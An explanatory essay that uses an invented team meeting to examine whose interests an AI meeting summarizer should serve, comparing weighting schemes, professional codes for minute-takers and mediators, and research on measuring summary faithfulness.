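# Whose interests an AI meeting summarizer should serve at work

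## How a meeting summary is made and who has a stake in it

A meeting summarizer is software that turns a meeting's speech into a written summary, usually with a list of decisions and action items (tasks assigned to named people). Current products combine speech recognition with a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some join a video call as an extra attendee, some come with the meeting platform, and others run on a device that one participant brings.

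People want different things from the same meeting summary. A manager may want a short list of tasks. An engineer who warned about a deadline may want the warning in writing, and a director who missed the call wants to know what happened. Any summary the software produces will suit some of them better than others, so someone has to decide whose interests it should serve.

YouGov's *One in three workers in Britain say they are using AI* found that 32% of workers use AI in their current job and that 44% of those users have it transcribe or summarise meetings, or about 14% of all workers. King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) reports that 40% of 506 UK businesses said in April 2026 that they used AI for administrative tasks, which include scheduling as well as note-taking. American numbers look lower. In a 2025 Gallup chart republished by the data-graphics site Voronoi,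 only 12% of workers who use AI use a meeting assistant or transcription tool. But Gallup asked about types of tool and YouGov about tasks, so someone who pastes a transcript into a general chatbot could count in YouGov's survey but not in Gallup's. None of these figures covers the people whose words end up in a summary, who must outnumber the users, since one user can record everyone in a meeting.

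### An invented meeting

In an invented example, a team holds a 40-minute video call to review a delayed product launch. Their employer has licensed a summarizer, which starts transcribing when the first people connect. Before Priya, the manager, joins, Omar tells the colleagues already on the call that he may take medical leave and asks them not to tell anyone else.

Priya, who writes the team's performance reviews, then joins and runs the meeting. Tom says that Priya overruled him after he warned in March that the launch date was unrealistic. Midway through, Lena, a junior analyst, mentions once that a test failed. Priya sets a new date and assigns the fix to Tom. Afterwards the summary goes to Ruth, a director who was not on the call.

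### From speech to summary

A meeting summary starts with capturing the audio. On the launch call, the employer's default setting did this, and in many products the host can switch recording on or off. Participants have less say and may not know it is happening. ABC News' *AI notetakers promise easy meeting recaps, but some professionals question their use* (2026) points out that an attendee can run a personal notetaking device without the others noticing. Employers don't fully control which tools workers use either. In a YouGov survey question about AI tools of every kind, 71% of workers who use AI said they used tools that their employer neither requires nor prohibits, and 11% said they used tools that it would frown on or had banned.

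Staff seem to care a good deal about being able to start and stop the recording easily. For *AutoMeet*, Baeuerle, Radyschevski and Pado (2025) built a trial summarizer and showed it to engineers in automotive research departments; two of the three authors worked at the car-parts maker Bosch. The engineers rated four possible privacy features from 1 (very important) to 6. They rated easy starting and stopping of the recording most important, with an average of 1.76, closely followed by automatic removal of personal data at 1.87.

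Speech recognition then turns the audio into text. The vendor normally chooses the recognition software, but an employer that builds its own system can choose for itself. The AutoMeet team, for example, ran Whisper, an open-source recogniser, on local machines to protect the data. Recognition errors can carry over into the summary. One engineer found "centering" in a summary where the speaker had said "sintering".

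Next, the software splits the transcript by voice and attaches names. To replace "speaker 2" with "Lena", it needs something to match against, such as a stored sample of her voice. ABC News reports that many notetakers create an acoustic signature for each speaker, and that privacy advocates worry about vendors doing so without consent. The vendor and the employer control this step, and a participant can at most decline to provide a sample.

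The language model's step matters most for the four people on the launch call. Given the labelled transcript and a written instruction, the model chooses what to include and how to word it in a single operation. The instruction can be short. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025), a review of two research competitions, used one that asked for "all key points, decisions, action items, and significant exchanges" and for clarity about who said what. The AutoMeet team told its model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, to leave out personal data such as names. They then checked more than 20 summaries by hand and found no private data in any, so a one-line instruction can evidently have a large effect on what a summary leaves out.

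The two instructions could lead to different summaries of the launch review. Under the one from the speech competitions, the model would probably write that Tom said he had warned about the date in March and that Priya had overruled him. Under AutoMeet's, it might write that someone had questioned the date in the spring. The transcript supports both sentences, but Tom and Priya would each strongly prefer a different one. AutoMeet also produces both a short summary and a long one, and Lena's single remark about the failed test is more likely to appear in the long one.

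The business that built the product usually writes the instruction, sometimes with templates the host can choose from. Speakers can influence the summary only through what they say. In *AI meeting scribes haven't created new power dynamics*, Rowe relays the security writer Bruce Schneier's warning that attendees can learn to do this deliberately, by using phrases such as "key takeaway" that the software treats as signs of importance.

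Action items create obligations. If a summary says "Tom to deliver the fix", Priya can hold him to it. Whether the software names the right person depends on what else it can see. Porada, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *OSynth*, tested two sets of commercial models on simulated meetings at Otter.ai, a company that sells a summarizer. With only the audio of one meeting, OpenAI's models named the right person for 49% of tasks and Google's for 7%. When the models also had the simulated company's slides, emails and voice samples, the figures rose to 69% and 63%. Employers therefore have a good reason to connect a summarizer to more of their files, but each connection adds information that could appear in a summary.

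The host, the employer or the vendor's default setting determines who gets the result, which arrives within seconds. The default can share it widely. Fortune (2026) describes assistants that stay on a call after some employees have left, transcribe the gossip of those who remain, and email the transcript to the full team. In AutoMeet's design, by contrast, a person checks and corrects each summary before it enters the company database, although the engineers rated compulsory approval (2.58) as less important than control of the recording.

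The summary is then stored. In the AutoMeet design, each set of minutes has a list of the people or groups who may open it, and a chatbot answers questions using the documents the person asking has permission to see. An employee could ask next year why the launch slipped and get an answer drawn from this meeting. ABC News reports that users of commercial products are often unsure where the data is stored and for how long, and that some companies resell data from their notetaking tools or train AI models on confidential transcripts.

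### Principals, affected parties and operators

A principal is a person or body whose instructions an assistant should act on and whose goals it should serve. An affected party is someone the summary can help or harm but who gives the summarizer no instructions. The operator is the business that sets up an AI model in a product and writes its standing instructions. The operator of an off-the-shelf summarizer is normally the vendor, which often builds on another company's model. An employer can also be an operator, as in the AutoMeet trial, where the engineers' own side of the industry acted as the operator.

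The word "should" matters in the definition of a principal. Priya can operate the summarizer on the launch call, but that doesn't settle whether it should serve her goals ahead of Tom's. A person can also meet one half of the definition without the other. Ruth gives no instructions, yet informing her is one of the main reasons for writing the summary.

As host, Priya wants clear decisions and tasks that people will carry out. She also has a personal interest in how the March episode reads. The speakers want the summary to represent them fairly, and sometimes they would prefer not to be quoted. Any of them might briefly become a principal, the person giving the tool instructions, as Tom would if he asked it for a recap of his own tasks. People who are discussed but not present, such as a customer or a job applicant, are the clearest example of affected parties, because they may never learn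 that the summary exists. Omar is in nearly the same position even though he is on the call, because he spoke about his own health without addressing the software.

Ruth depends on the summary more than anyone who attended. Khan, Kirstein and colleagues (2026) observe in *Speak for Me* that summaries and recordings let an absent person look back at a meeting but not step in while the others are still negotiating the outcome. They add that decisions made without the relevant people are hard to reverse. By the time Ruth reads about the new date, Priya has already set it. Ruth needs enough information from the summary to tell whether she should reopen the matter.

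The employer's interests differ from Priya's. The employer pays for the tool and wants a searchable, dependable record, which could also turn up in a lawsuit. If a manager dismissed a sound warning, the company has an interest in knowing, even if the manager would rather it didn't. The vendor wants the employer to renew the contract and sometimes wants the data too. Because the employer is the customer, the vendor has a commercial reason to please the people who approve the purchase over the people the software records.

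### The power of whoever writes the minutes

These stakes do not depend on AI. *Meeting minutes as symbolic action* (McEachern, 1998) follows a theatre organization whose administrator used the minutes of a board meeting to influence the members to vote to disband it. This is one case, and a summarizer has no aim as the administrator did, but the person who picks the template or edits the draft may well have one.

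Rowe describes a more ordinary version. Years ago, he noticed that the notes he took in meetings and sent round became the reference for what the group had decided and who had to do what. He sees this as the way organizations remember things, not as manipulation, and argues that AI notetakers have automated a power that note-takers already had. That seems right, but automation also changes how much the record gets checked and how many meetings have a record at all.

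The older practice of taking minutes included time to check them. Under a 2014 minute-writing guide from the University of St Andrews medical school, the minute-taker sends a draft to the chair within a few days. The chair approves it, the minutes go out, and the next meeting usually opens by agreeing or correcting them. This procedure favours the chair, who on the launch call would be Priya, but it gives Tom and Lena a set time to object. A summary that reaches Ruth's inbox within seconds gives them no such time unless the employer adds a step for it.

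Readers may not correct for this. *Are We On Track?* (2025) tested AI aids that prompted people to reflect on a meeting's goals during the meeting. It reports that participants often accepted the AI's version of their goals without examining it, and sometimes missed discrepancies as a result. Six of them at first believed that the generated goals matched their own. The trial was small and did not involve summaries, so it is only suggestive here. The King's College London survey was larger and also suggests that many workers don't consistently check AI output. Of 837 workers who use AI, 44% said they usually or always check its output and 25% said they rarely or never do. People who attended a meeting can at least compare the summary with their own memory of it, which Ruth cannot do.

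The AutoMeet engineers estimated that someone writes minutes for only 38.5% of their meetings. They mostly blamed lack of time, and some said nobody had settled whose job it was. They expected a full pipeline to raise the share to about 55%. So a summarizer often creates a written record of a meeting that people would otherwise only have remembered. It can also record parts of a meeting that no human would have written up. A secretary, for example, would probably not have put Omar's remark, made before the manager arrived, under item one.

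### Four conflicts in the launch review

The conflict over blame is the most obvious. Tom would like the summary to include his March warning and Priya's decision to overrule him. Priya might prefer "the team reviewed the timeline and agreed a new date", which leaves nobody at fault. She writes Tom's performance review, so the wording could affect him for some time. An action item that assigns Tom the fix without mentioning his warning could lead a reader to think he caused the delay. The software has only Tom's account of what happened in March and can't check it, so even "Tom warned in March" would claim more than the transcript supports.

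Lena risks being left out of the summary. She was the most junior person to speak and said one sentence in 40 minutes, which a model could easily drop when it condenses the call to a page. That sentence may also be the most important of the meeting if the failed test affects the new date. Lena has an interest in having her remark on the record in case the launch goes wrong again. Probably nobody on the call wants it left out, but her interest competes with everyone's wish for a short summary.

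Omar asked the people present to keep the matter to themselves, and he may not have considered that the summarizer was, in a sense, present too. An accurate summary would harm him because it would disclose what he said in confidence. Priya could say in good faith that a manager planning a new launch date needs to know who will be around to do the work. Omar could answer that he should decide when to tell her.

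Ruth missed the meeting and will rely on the summary. She wants it to be short but to include whatever would change her mind about the new date, probably Lena's failed test and possibly Tom's warning. She outranks Priya, so she has good reason to read the passage that Priya has most reason to soften. But a summarizer that told Ruth everything relevant to the date would also have to tell her about Omar's leave.

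## Competing answers to whose interests come first

Ruth and Omar can't both get everything they want from the summary of the launch call, so whoever sets the summarizer's policy needs a rule about whose interests come first. The rule could favor the employer, favor the person who asks for the summary, or treat all the participants equally. It could also put the accuracy of the record ahead of any person's interests, or give extra protection to the people with the least power. A real policy would probably mix these rules, but each one used alone would produce a different summary.

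### The employer, or whoever asks

One answer is to put the employer first, because it pays for the tool and loses money when its staff make decisions on bad information. This would help Tom, because a summarizer that served the company would include his account of March whether or not Priya liked it.

But a company can't type an instruction, so someone has to do it on the company's behalf, and on the launch call that would probably be Priya. Even when it is clear what a company wants, it may want things that hurt its staff. For example, knowing about Omar's leave would help it plan. A defender could reply that employers need people to speak freely, so they have their own reason to keep Omar's confidence, and that a policy written before the meeting stops Priya from deciding alone what the company wants. The point about policy is stronger, because an employer that is about to cut jobs may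 not care how freely people speak next year.

Serving whoever asks for the summary is appealing because it is simple. The user knows what they need it for, so the software doesn't have to guess. If Tom asks for a recap of his own tasks, nobody has much reason to complain about what it leaves out.

A problem arises when one person's summary goes to others as the record of the meeting. Priya could ask for a short note with the new date and Tom's task, while Ruth could ask for everything that bears on the date, including Omar's leave. The record would then depend on who asked first. Separate versions, each labelled with the requester's name, would solve this for personal notes but help Ruth less. If she received a summary labelled "prepared for Priya", she would know that something may be missing, but not what.

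### All the participants, or the record itself

Everyone on the call spoke, and none of them agreed to count for less than the others. That is a good reason to treat them equally, but it isn't obvious what the summarizer should equalize. If it gave each person equal space, Lena's one sentence would fill a quarter of the page, or a fifth if Ruth counts. If it gave everyone's wishes equal weight, Priya's wish to avoid blame would count as much as Tom's wish not to be blamed for a date he says he opposed. A strict rule that considered only participants would also ignore Ruth, who wasn't one but is the summary's main reader.

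One solution is to count only each person's interest in fair representation. The summary would include Tom's account, and Priya's answer to it if she gave one. This seems right, although the outcome then depends mostly on a judgement about which interests deserve to count, and equality applies only after that judgement.

Putting accuracy first avoids ranking people, so the software wouldn't need information about who outranks whom. An inaccurate summary is of little use to anyone who has to act on it, and people who disagree about other things can still start from the same accurate record.

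A summary can mislead even when every sentence in it is true. "The launch is late, the team set a new date, and Tom owns the fix" is accurate, but it would leave Ruth with the wrong idea. The usual solution is to forbid material omissions, which leave out facts that could change a reasonable reader's view of the decision. That rule would put Lena's failed test in the summary, but someone would have to judge what matters to Ruth, so the summary would still depend on a particular person's needs.

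A duty to be accurate also gives the software no reason to keep Omar's confidence. It does permit the software to keep it, because avoiding false statements doesn't require writing down every true one. The reason has to come from elsewhere, such as contextual integrity, the theory that information should flow only as the norms of its setting allow.

### The people with the least power

Mistakes in a summary can hurt some people more than others. If the software misrepresents Priya, she can correct the text or write to Ruth. Lena can do the same in principle, but a junior analyst who disputes her manager's minutes takes a risk that the manager doesn't, and Priya also writes the performance reviews. So there is a case for making the summarizer more careful about errors that would hurt Lena, Tom or Omar than about those that would hurt Priya.

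Critics of this position have a serious point that it could make the summaries harder to trust. Tom could be wrong about March, and Priya could have had good reasons to overrule him. If Ruth knew that the software favored junior staff, she would have to discount whatever it wrote about their complaints, including the justified ones. It is also hard to tell who has the least power, since Lena is the most junior person but Omar may have the most to lose.

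A better version bases protection on the situation rather than on who is weakest. Anyone can ask for a remark to stay private, anyone who receives a task can dispute its wording, and a failed test goes into the summary no matter who mentions it. These rules would mostly help junior people, who would need them more often, but they would also help Priya in a meeting where Ruth was writing the reviews. This version is more defensible because it gives up the claim that the weakest person's interests should win.

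### Scoring three drafts

It is possible to state most of these positions in one formula. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, give a version of it for an assistant with several users. Applied to summaries, it tells the designer to choose the summary *a* that maximizes

Σ wᵢUᵢ(a), subject to hard constraints.

Here Uᵢ(a) is a score for how well summary *a* serves person *i*, and the authority weight, wᵢ, is how much that person's interests count. The software multiplies each person's score by their weight and adds up the results. A hard constraint is a rule that excludes a summary however high its total.

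Suppose the summarizer has three drafts of the launch review. Draft A covers the launch delay, the new date and Tom's ownership of the fix. Draft B adds Tom's account of giving a warning and being overruled, Lena's failed test and Omar's possible leave. Draft C is Draft B without the mention of Omar's leave. The scores below, out of 10, are invented.

| Draft | Priya | Tom | Lena | Omar | Ruth | Total | Lowest score |
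|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 25 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 9 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 30 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 35 | 4 |

With equal weights, draft C wins with 35 points. It also wins under maximin, which picks the draft with the highest minimum score, regardless of the total. The lowest individual score is 2 under A, 0 under B and 4 under C. Maximin is one way to formalize extra protection for the vulnerable, but it protects whoever has the lowest score, and under draft C that person is Priya.

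Under a strict order of authority, the software instead uses only the top person's scores, moving to the next person only to break a tie. If Ruth comes first, B wins because she gives it a 10, and Omar's zero has no effect. If Priya comes first, A wins. If Lena comes first, B and C tie at 8, and the next person's scores decide.

Numerical weights fall between these extremes. Give Ruth a weight of 5, Priya 3 and everyone else 1:

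- Draft A: 5×4 + 3×9 + 2 + 3 + 7 = 59
- Draft B: 5×10 + 3×3 + 9 + 8 + 0 = 76
- Draft C: 5×8 + 3×4 + 8 + 8 + 7 = 75

B wins by one point, so the software discloses Omar's medical leave to a director. If Ruth's weight were 4 instead of 5, C would win 67 to 66. Nobody could justify the choice between 4 and 5 precisely enough for Omar's privacy to depend on it.

Adding a constraint that bars the software from passing on confidences removes B. Ruth's first choice becomes C, which also wins under the 5-3-1 weights, by 75 to 59. Only a rule that strongly favours Priya still produces A. If everyone else has a weight of 1, for example, hers has to exceed 3. A second constraint, against material omissions, removes A, which leaves out the failed test. Only C is then left, so it wins under any weights.

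The example is limited evidence because different invented scores and drafts could change the result. Adding scores assumes that a point for Priya is worth the same as a point for Lena, and no measurement shows that. If Priya's feelings about the summary were four times as strong as her scores suggest, her scores would be 36, 12 and 16, and A would win under equal weights by 52 to 47. Maximin also requires a comparison between people, but only of who is worse off. A strict order requires no such comparison because it uses each person's own ranking, but it ignores how much anyone else loses.

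The scores also combine things that perhaps shouldn't count equally, such as Priya's wish to look good and Tom's interest in a fair account. The employer has no column, so its interests can count only through the weights and constraints it sets.

The two constraints can also conflict. Draft C satisfies both because the software can omit Omar's leave and still give Ruth a fair picture of the decision. If only Omar could do the fix, his leave would be material to the new date. Draft B would then break the rule about confidences, A and C would break the rule about omissions, and no draft would satisfy both. A policy with two hard constraints therefore needs to settle in advance which one gives way, or when the software should stop and ask a person.

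### Professions with divided duties

People in several professions already keep records or handle confidential information for parties who want different things. Their codes of conduct rely much more on fixed duties than on weighing one party's interests against another's.

The company secretary, who takes the minutes of board meetings, is the closest match for a workplace summarizer. ICSA's *Minute taking* (2017), guidance from the British professional body for company secretaries, makes the secretary responsible to the chairman for preparing the minutes. But it says the secretary acts in the interests of the company and "not those of individual directors". One of the key skills it lists for a minute-taker is the confidence to stand firm when someone asks for a change that would make the record inaccurate. ICSA's successor repeats that advice in *What are minutes and why do we need them?*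 (2024). On the launch call, a secretary who followed this advice could accept Priya's corrections but couldn't replace Tom's account with "the team agreed a new date".

ICSA's guidance on dissent is useful for Tom's case. Directors can ask for the minutes to record their disagreement, and the normal practice is to agree. If a director raises a new objection at the next meeting, the secretary should record it as a new matter rather than add it to the old minutes. By that standard, the summary of the launch review should include Tom's remark as something he said there, and the software shouldn't edit the notes from March. The comparison is limited because ICSA wrote for boards, whose members don't usually write one another's performance reviews.

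Court reporters owe less to any one side. NCRA's *Code of Professional Ethics*, which binds members of the US National Court Reporters Association, requires them to be fair and impartial toward each participant and to offer comparable services to all parties. AAERT's *Code of Professional Ethics*, for people who make and transcribe digital recordings, adds a duty to be truthful and accurate at all times. Being impartial is easier when the job is to take down every word. A summarizer has to leave out most of them, and its unfairness is likely to come from which ones it omits.

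Reporters also have a stricter rule about going off the record than Omar would like. According to *The importance of neutrality*, a page from the court reporting firm Planet Depos, the reporter keeps the record open until all parties agree to stop. If a summarizer followed that rule, Omar's request would protect him only if his colleagues had accepted it. A more transferable idea comes from NCRA's *Guidelines for Professional Practice*, which call for a header or footer on each page of an uncertified draft that marks it as uncertified. A summary that reaches Ruth unchecked could carry a similar notice.

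The rules for mediators would suit Omar much better. Under *The Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005), which three American legal and dispute-resolution bodies adopted, a mediator can't pass on what someone says in a private session without that person's consent. The standards also provide a counterexample to the argument that the employer should come first because it pays. A mediator may accept unequal fees from the parties but shouldn't let the difference affect their impartiality, and must withdraw if they can't stay impartial.

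However, a mediator would not help Ruth. Under the standards, mediators should not tell outsiders how the parties acted. If required to report, they may say whether the parties attended and whether they reached a resolution. Ruth would learn that the team had agreed on a date but nothing about the failed test. Mediation also depends on the parties' own choices, including their choice of mediator, whereas the employer alone chose the summarizer.

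The occupational physician, a doctor who advises on health at work, has the most obviously divided job. The British Medical Association's *The occupational physician* (2023) says the precise duties depend on what the employer or customer requires, and that the service should both protect workers and advise management. Yet the Faculty of Occupational Medicine's *Competency 4* (2013) describes an ethical duty on health professionals to put the individual employee's interests first. The International Commission on Occupational Health's *Code of Ethics* (2012) calls for service to workers' health, impartiality and "full professional independence". An employer can therefore decide what the doctor advises on without controlling the advice.

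In practice, physicians manage the conflict largely through consent. Ballard (2024) reports a poll in which 98% of occupational health professionals said they get a worker's documented consent before preparing a report for the employer, and ask whether the worker wants to see it first. But consent doesn't eliminate the conflict. The Faculty of Occupational Medicine warns that when a worker refuses, the employer will act on whatever information it has, which may not be in the worker's interest. The Faculty also recognizes exceptions to consent for legal requirements and the public interest.

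The same procedure would fit parts of the launch summary. Tom could see the sentence about March before Ruth does, and Omar could decide whether his leave is mentioned to anyone. But Priya should not get the same veto over Tom's account, because a medical report concerns one person and a meeting summary concerns several. A physician can also refuse an improper request and lose a client over it. A summarizer refuses Priya only if the vendor or the employer has set it up to do so, so the professional duty falls on them.

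### Several principals, one agent

Economists use the term "common agency" for a situation in which several principals independently try to influence the same agent. Bernheim and Whinston (1986) studied this in *Common Agency*. One of their examples is a brand manager who reports to both a marketing and a finance vice-president, each with some control over the manager's pay.

In their model, the principals can observe the outcome but not what the agent does. Each principal promises payments that depend on the outcome, and the agent responds to the combined offer. Together, the principals pay the least that would get the agent to act as it does, because any principal can cancel the others' offers with its own and propose a new total. If a cheaper total existed, one of them would already have proposed it.

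Even if the principals get the agent to act at low cost, it may still take the wrong action. Competing principals get the best action only if they could have cooperated to get it at the same cost as if they could watch the agent directly. If being unable to watch the agent would add costs even for cooperating principals, competition between them generally makes the outcome worse.

The model fits a human note-taker who hopes for a promotion from both Priya and Ruth. It fits software less well, since a summarizer has no salary, although its vendor does want to please whoever renews the contract. The model is still useful for showing what efficiency leaves out. Lena and Omar have nothing to offer the agent, so in the model it has no incentive to serve them, and an arrangement that is efficient for Priya and Ruth could still be terrible for Omar.

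Bernheim and Whinston also point out that a company's shareholders can disagree and still count as one principal, because the company has a procedure for deciding managers' pay collectively. An employer could similarly settle on one policy for summaries before any meeting. Qian, Fang and Li (2026) observe in *MPAC* that when no principal has authority over the others, the options are mutual agreement, a rule fixed in advance or an arbiter everyone accepts.

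### Why people misstate what they want

The three-draft example assumed that everyone's scores were honest. A summarizer that had to learn the scores from people would have a harder time. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that acts for several humans and has to infer what they value from their behaviour. The robot tries to maximize some measure of their joint welfare, such as the sum of their payoffs or the payoff of the worst-off person. A lone human would want the robot to learn the truth, but when there are several, each may do better by misleading it.

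Ruth could do this with the three drafts. Her honest scores are 10 for B and 8 for C, and under equal weights C wins by 35 to 30. If she exaggerates her dislike of C by scoring it 2, its total falls to 29 and her favourite, B, wins. Tom could do the same. Omar could respond by raising his score for C from 7 to 10, which would put C ahead again at 32 to 30, but the scores would then no longer measure what people want.

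Fickinger and colleagues show that a better formula for combining people's preferences won't remove the problem. They apply a theorem that the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 to cases where people care little about the act of showing their preferences and a lot about what the robot does afterwards. In these cases, a deterministic method can give everyone a strategy that is best whatever the others do only if it limits the possible outcomes to two or lets one person choose. If such a method can select any of three drafts and no one person decides, someone will sometimes have a reason to answer tactically.

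In a small simulation, two people each demonstrated a route across a grid, and the software inferred one set of goals from both. When their goals overlapped, the second person did best by taking the route they preferred. When the first person wanted something the second cared nothing about, the second did better by taking a misleading route. Meeting attendees do something similar when they say "key takeaway" before their own remarks so that the summarizer will notice them.

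One partial remedy is to learn people's preferences from actions that already have consequences for them, such as doing their own work, so that they lose something by faking a preference. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) propose this in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, a follow-up with the same main title. In a vote with three voters and three options, the share of possible preferences open to manipulation fell from a third to a ninth when the voters cared as much about the direct effects of their own choice as about the result.

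Board minutes offer a rough equivalent for meetings, since a director who wants a dissent recorded usually has their name put beside it. If Tom knew that his account of March would appear under his name, he would have more reason to get it right. But Lena might stay silent rather than have her name next to a failed test. A respondent to ICSA's consultation similarly wrote that naming individuals affects what directors will say.

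Exaggeration affects hard constraints less because they don't depend on how strongly people say they feel. Once the policy bars confidences from the summary, Ruth gains nothing by giving draft C a low score to get B. People would instead have to argue about what belongs in each category. Priya could say that one failed test wasn't material, and someone would have to decide whether she was right.

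## Measuring whether a summary is faithful

Any policy for the summarizer will probably require accuracy, so someone has to check summaries against the meeting. Researchers usually check whether a summary is faithful, meaning that what people said in the meeting supports everything in it. In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) ask whether an ordinary reader, going only by the source document, would judge a claim to be true. A claim fails if it contradicts the document, misrepresents it or adds something the document doesn't support.

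A summary is faithful if it reports what was said on the call, even if what was said is false. Suppose Lena said that a test failed, but she misremembered and it had passed. "Lena said that a test failed" would still be faithful. If the software looked up the test log and wrote "the test passed", the sentence would be true but unfaithful, since nobody on the call said so.

Usefulness is a separate measure and depends on the reader. Companies often measure it by asking users. Zhong, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Evaluating AI Meeting Summaries with a Reusable Cross-Domain Pipeline*, report that thumbs-up ratings for the meeting notes in Cisco's Webex rose from about 69% to 81% over two months. But readers can't mark a summary down for leaving out something they never knew about. Ruth might well give a thumbs-up to Draft A, the short version without Tom's account or the failed test.

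### Counting claims

To score faithfulness, a person or a model splits the summary into single claims, each stating one fact, and checks every claim against the transcript. Coverage works the same way, but over a list of the meeting's key points:

Faithfulness = supported claims ÷ all claims in the summary

Coverage = key points that the summary contains ÷ all key points on the list

Draft A makes three claims: the launch is late, the team has a new date, and Tom owns the fix. The transcript supports all three, so the draft's faithfulness is 1.0. Suppose the list of key points has those three plus Tom's account of his warning, his account of being overruled, and Lena's failed test. Draft A contains three of the six, so its coverage is 0.5.

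A summary can therefore be completely faithful and still favor one side. Draft A, which suits Priya best, gets the same faithfulness score of 1.0 as Draft C, which contains all six points. A vendor could truthfully advertise perfect faithfulness for a product that always wrote summaries like Draft A.

Coverage gives the two drafts different scores, but only because of what is on the list. If Priya wrote the list, it might include only the first three points, and Draft A would score 1.0. If someone added Omar's possible leave as a seventh point, Draft B would score 1.0 and Draft C only 0.86, so the software would score higher for repeating something said in confidence.

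*Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026) relies on minutes that a person wrote. Its annotators answer two yes-or-no questions about each fact in a generated summary: whether the transcript supports it, and whether the minute-taker thought it worth recording. A summary may state the meeting's length correctly, for example, even though the minute-taker didn't think it worth recording. This separates faithfulness from importance, but any bias the minute-taker had will affect the answers to the second question.

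Zhong and colleagues had two language models each draft a list of points and decisions, then used further steps to compare and merge the drafts. For 22 internal company meetings, people also reviewed the lists, which averaged about 36 items. Besides coverage, the team scores "completeness", or how much detail a summary keeps about the points it covers. A summary that reports that a committee approved an extension but omits the deadline gets full credit for coverage and less for completeness.

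The "accuracy" score compares a summary's claims with the list, not with the transcript, so a claim can be faithful to the meeting and still count as inaccurate because nobody listed it. This probably explains much of why accuracy was only 0.42 to 0.47 for White House press briefings, against about 0.7 for company and city council meetings. The briefing summaries made about 1.4 claims for every item on the list, while the others made just over one. The low scores therefore don't mean that more than half of what the summaries said about the briefings was false.

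How a checker splits sentences also affects the score. Suppose a summary adds "Tom said he warned in April and Priya overruled him" to Draft A's three claims. If the checker treats the new sentence as one claim, the wrong month makes it false and faithfulness is 3/4, or 0.75. If it splits the sentence in two, only the claim about April is false and faithfulness is 4/5, or 0.8. The average gives a wrong month the same weight as an error that blames Tom for someone else's decision.

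Before language models could check claims, researchers mostly compared a summary with one a person had written. ROUGE, from 2004, counts the words and word sequences they share. BERTScore, from 2020, compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the words' meanings, so it can give credit for a synonym. Neither checks facts. "Priya overruled Tom" and "Tom overruled Priya" contain the same three words, so comparing them would give a perfect score for single-word overlap. Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025) note in *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* that these scores agree poorly with human judgement.

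### How well software finds the errors

Checking every claim by hand is slow, so most teams now ask a second language model to judge the summary. In *DIAL-SUMMER*, Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026) tested how far to trust such a judge. They had a Llama model summarize conversations between a person and an AI assistant, and kept 192 summaries. Two annotators checked each summary for each of ten types of error, marked the relevant sentences and recorded their reasons. The researchers then settled any disagreements.

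Five of the error types concern who spoke and when, and the other five concern what they said. The table shows how often two of the judges were right about eight of the ten types, with invented examples from the launch review. The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's success rate on summaries with the error and on summaries without it, so guessing gets about 50%.

| Error | Example | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
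|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong order | "After Priya set the date, Lena reported a failed test" | 78.4% | 73.4% |
| Missed turn | No mention of Lena's remark | 82.9% | 60.3% |
| Wrong speaker | "Priya reported a failed test" | 70.8% | 72.9% |
| Speech presented as fact | "Tom warned in March" | 78.0% | 56.8% |
| Details wrongly linked | "A test failed in March" | 68.8% | 54.1% |
| Changed meaning | "Tom called the date ambitious" | 55.0% | 51.6% |
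| Invented statement | "Lena offered to rerun the test" | 62.8% | 64.7% |
| Added explanation | "Priya overruled Tom to please Ruth" | 72.9% | 73.2% |

One of the other two types, an assumption about a speaker's identity, such as their gender, never occurred in these summaries. The other is the omission of any detail, which the researchers considered too strict a standard to test the judges on.

At least one distortion or invention appeared in 70.3% of the summaries, and 20.8% presented a speaker's statement as fact. Most types of error affected only one sentence when they occurred, so a summary could get a high average score for faithfulness and still misrepresent Tom in its one bad sentence.

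The judges were mediocre at catching these errors. The best result for detecting whether a summary contained any distortion or invention was 68.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both judges did little better than chance at detecting changed meaning, which is worrying because "ambitious" and "unrealistic" would give Ruth quite different ideas of what Tom said. These models date from 2025, and current ones may do better. The conversations were also easier than a meeting in one respect, since each had only two speakers, called "Human" and "Assistant".

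Model judges also tend to err by being too generous. *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* looked at facts on which two human annotators agreed with each other but the model judge disagreed with them. The judge was too generous in 87% to 94% of those cases. A faithfulness score from an unchecked model judge is therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

A smaller model trained for the task can do about as well as a large general one. FaithLens, for example, has 8 billion parameters. Si and colleagues had a stronger model write explanations for claims that already had correct labels, and threw out examples where the model got the label wrong or the explanation didn't help. They then trained FaithLens further with one reward for a correct verdict and another for an explanation that led a weaker model to the correct verdict.

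Across 12 datasets, FaithLens averaged 86.4 on macro-F1 and GPT-5.2 averaged 86.1. Macro-F1 is a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to finding faithful and unfaithful claims. Checking 1,200 examples cost about $0.10 with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2. On summaries of city council meetings, DeepSeek-V3.2-Think scored 91.4, FaithLens 87.2 and GPT-5.2 79.8. An employer that cared only about accuracy on meetings might choose DeepSeek, while one that wanted to check every summary might prefer FaithLens for its low cost.

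These results look much better than those in DIAL-SUMMER, but the two tests used different scores and different data, so the gap doesn't show that FaithLens would catch the errors that GPT-5 missed. FaithLens also checks only claims that are in the summary, so it would pass Draft A. Its explanations could still help in a dispute, because Tom could see why the software accepted a sentence about him and point to the part of the transcript it had misread.

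### Sentences open to two readings

Some summary sentences can't be clearly judged faithful or unfaithful. "Tom said the launch was unrealistic in March" could mean that he already had doubts in March, which the transcript supports, or that launching in March was unrealistic, which it doesn't.

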